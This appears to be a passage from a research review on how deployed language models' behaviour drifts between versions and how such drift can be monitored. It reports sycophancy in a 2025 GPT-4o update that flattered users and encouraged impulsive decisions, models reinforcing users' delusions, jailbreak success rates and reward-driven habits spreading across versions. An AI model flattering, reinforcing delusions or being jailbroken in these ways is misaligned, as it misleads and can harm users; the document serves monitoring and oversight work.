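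Nghiem and colleagues tracked models during training, testing both the seven-trait and persona-vector monitors at 13 checkpoints per run. But each main run used a single dataset and made only two passes through 1,000 examples. SafeAnchor's refusal check covered several rounds of training on different subjects, which is closer to what a deployed model goes through, but it measured only one disposition.

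A more direct test would put one model through 50 small updates, each with a few harmful answers in the training data, and measure every version. If each update lowered the self-interest score by half a point, Kaplan's test would rarely detect a difference between consecutive versions. With reasoning off, comparing each version with the original would usually reveal a difference by about the 16th update.

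Running all three batteries twice, with reasoning both on and off, would take 1,580 answers per version, or 79,000 for the whole series. Testing each version separately at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms per battery and reasoning setting even without drift, so the researchers would need a control chart with a fixed baseline. They would also need to keep the original model and retest it alongside each new version, because Kaplan found that an unchanged model's score could vary by up to about three points between servers.

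## Records of deployed models changing between versions

Deployed models go through long series of updates, but not under experimental conditions. Most public evidence of changes between versions comes from outsiders who repeated a test and from companies that explained a fault after users complained.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. It compares how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to programmers answered the same questions. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

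| Measure | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 1,000 | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 500 | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 100 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 100 | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |
| Code that ran and passed as submitted | 50 | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
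| Code that passed after removing extra text | 50 | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

The two models often changed in opposite directions. On sensitive questions, which come closest to measuring a disposition, GPT-4 became more cautious and GPT-3.5 became slightly less cautious.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often answers differed between two runs of the same version. On 1,506 opinion-survey questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the change. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones, which mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

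Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behavior but did not show a loss of ability, as many readers had assumed it did. The code results support them. The June version's code was if anything better, but its submissions failed because it put formatting marks around the code. Format also contributed to an apparent improvement in GPT-4's score on questions that required several searches, which rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had found answers but written them in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

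The first version of the study's prime-number test used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84% overall.

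These results are compatible because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used have such a factor. A model that tried a few small divisors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' test and fail Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June version had mostly stopped writing out steps, even when asked to, so it had lost a useful habit but perhaps not an ability.

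*ChatLog* (Tu, Li et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly over several months and found that its performance changed in steps. Its score on a reading test fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Performance then stayed stable until another change between June and July. The paper attributes this pattern to new versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

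The automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for roughly five days.

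OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

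The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer for early trials, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

This was a single update that users noticed within days, not a slow drift, but it shows how a measure of short-term approval can fail as a check. User approval served first as a training reward and then as a release test. If people enjoy flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and an A/B test based on similar reactions counts the result as an improvement. The testers who had doubts were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

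OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the problem before the release. It also reports that users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day, a measure that had become important to the company.

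The change may also have begun earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI restored the late March version, which the reporters count among the sycophantic ones. They write that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Going back one version undid the latest change but not any earlier shift toward sycophancy. Still, two updates in about a month are far from a long drift, and there are no public measurements of how sycophantic each version was.

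### A verbal habit that grew over several versions

The closest documented case of gradual drift is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors more and more often.

ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI found this while checking complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and didn't consider it alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and an investigation found that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word, so "goblin" was about 78 times as common per response there as in other responses.

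A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The reward applied only to that personality, but during training the use of creature words grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, became training examples and strengthened the habit.

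OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the words.

This process has several features of slow drift. A small, steady incentive acted across successive versions, no single use of "goblin" looked like a fault, and the habit spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. But the company noticed the increase in its November check, which included the words at a safety researcher's request, and set it aside. The words were also easy to count once someone thought of them, whereas a growing tendency to flatter or give in to pressure couldn't be tracked by counting a single word.

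### Repeated tests under one model name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT models respond to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. The researchers scored harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

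Researchers compared their own early October 2025 conversations with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the project whose method they had adapted. Both sets used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, through the API, the interface that lets programs use a model. Harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones about tenfold in August, but by October the balance had reversed. These scores came from a GPT-5 grader, but human graders also found the October version more helpful than harmful, by about 2.6 to 1.

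GPT-4o's scores stayed roughly level between the two dates, so a difference in the simulated user or the grading is less likely to have caused the reversal, although 14 conversations per model is a small sample. The most natural explanation is a change to the model, which may have been deliberate. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention an October update intended to recognize distress and calm conversations down. If that update was already live, the test recorded a safety improvement. Two dates are too few to show whether the change came in one step.

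API tests also don't fully reflect what users see. In the October tests, GPT-4o's score for harmful behavior was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the ordinary chat interface.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for changes that could break software built on a model. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. Newer models sometimes broke format rules that older ones had followed, for example by wrapping the requested data in extra information. Much of the comparison is between models of different sizes and generations, which users would expect to differ.

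Chishti and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next, though the model name had not changed. They suggest a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but randomness could explain the result equally well. They also saw code from identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If a model's code failed a test 20% of the time, three passing runs one day and at least one failure in three runs the next would occur about 25% of the time. They describe the study as exploratory and list randomness among the possible causes of drift.

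The test itself can produce apparent drift, too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every model's ratings of the same items differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study attributes most of the extra difference to the items being reordered each day, since a day's news could hardly change the judgment of actions taken months or years earlier. After 25 days, several models' ratings of presidential actions differed from their earlier ones by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than those models differed from others on the same day.

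A change can also be confined to one kind of behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested a model under the most specific name its provider offered. One component of the bias had halved, while a closely related one had stayed the same. The model had also started refusing two questions about veterinary medicine. It had reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but did so in every run of the later configuration that came closest to the original results.

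### Changes outside the weights

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained why users of its programming tool had been complaining for weeks that the model had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
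- On April 16, it told the model to write less, which hurt the quality of its code, and withdrew the instruction four days later.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to write less, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Users' specific, reproducible reports led to the fixes.

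The cause was three abrupt changes to the software around the models, though from outside the result could easily have passed for gradual drift in the weights. Someone who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing, because the changes didn't affect the API.

### Tracking changes from outside

Several groups now monitor models continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. The method tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to a single next token, which can reveal changes too small to notice in ordinary answers. It found 37 suspected changes, affecting about 15% of the endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked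 about some of the changes, two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

Many endpoints don't reveal such probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the mix of answers, then sends them repeatedly. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found that stability differed greatly between providers serving nominally the same model, and within single providers.

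A new server setting and a weakened refusal might both trigger the alarm, so the alarm alone may not show which one occurred. An evaluator can still use the alarm's date to decide when to repeat a fuller test.

### Gaps in the public record

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) whose dispositions drifted gradually over a long period without anyone noticing while it happened. The goblins come closest, but they were a habit of style, and OpenAI noticed them early.

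That absence is only weak evidence that such drift is rare. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models or the logs of their updates, so they can't tell whether a change in behavior came from retraining, a new instruction or a faulty server. Providers choose what to publish, and the detailed accounts of GPT-4o and Claude Code followed public complaints, which are more likely when a change is sudden and annoying. A decline too slow for users to notice would prompt neither complaints nor an explanation, so it would go unrecorded unless someone later compared old and new versions.

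The existing tests also do not rule out small changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews several studies of deployed models, including Chen et al., Tu et al. and Kirgis et al., and notes that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

Past changes are difficult to measure because old versions become unavailable. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. Kirgis and colleagues could make their comparison only because SpiralBench's August results had been saved. A provider that has kept its old weights could still run one fixed set of questions on every version it has released. Outsiders could do the same for open-weight models whose earlier versions remain available.
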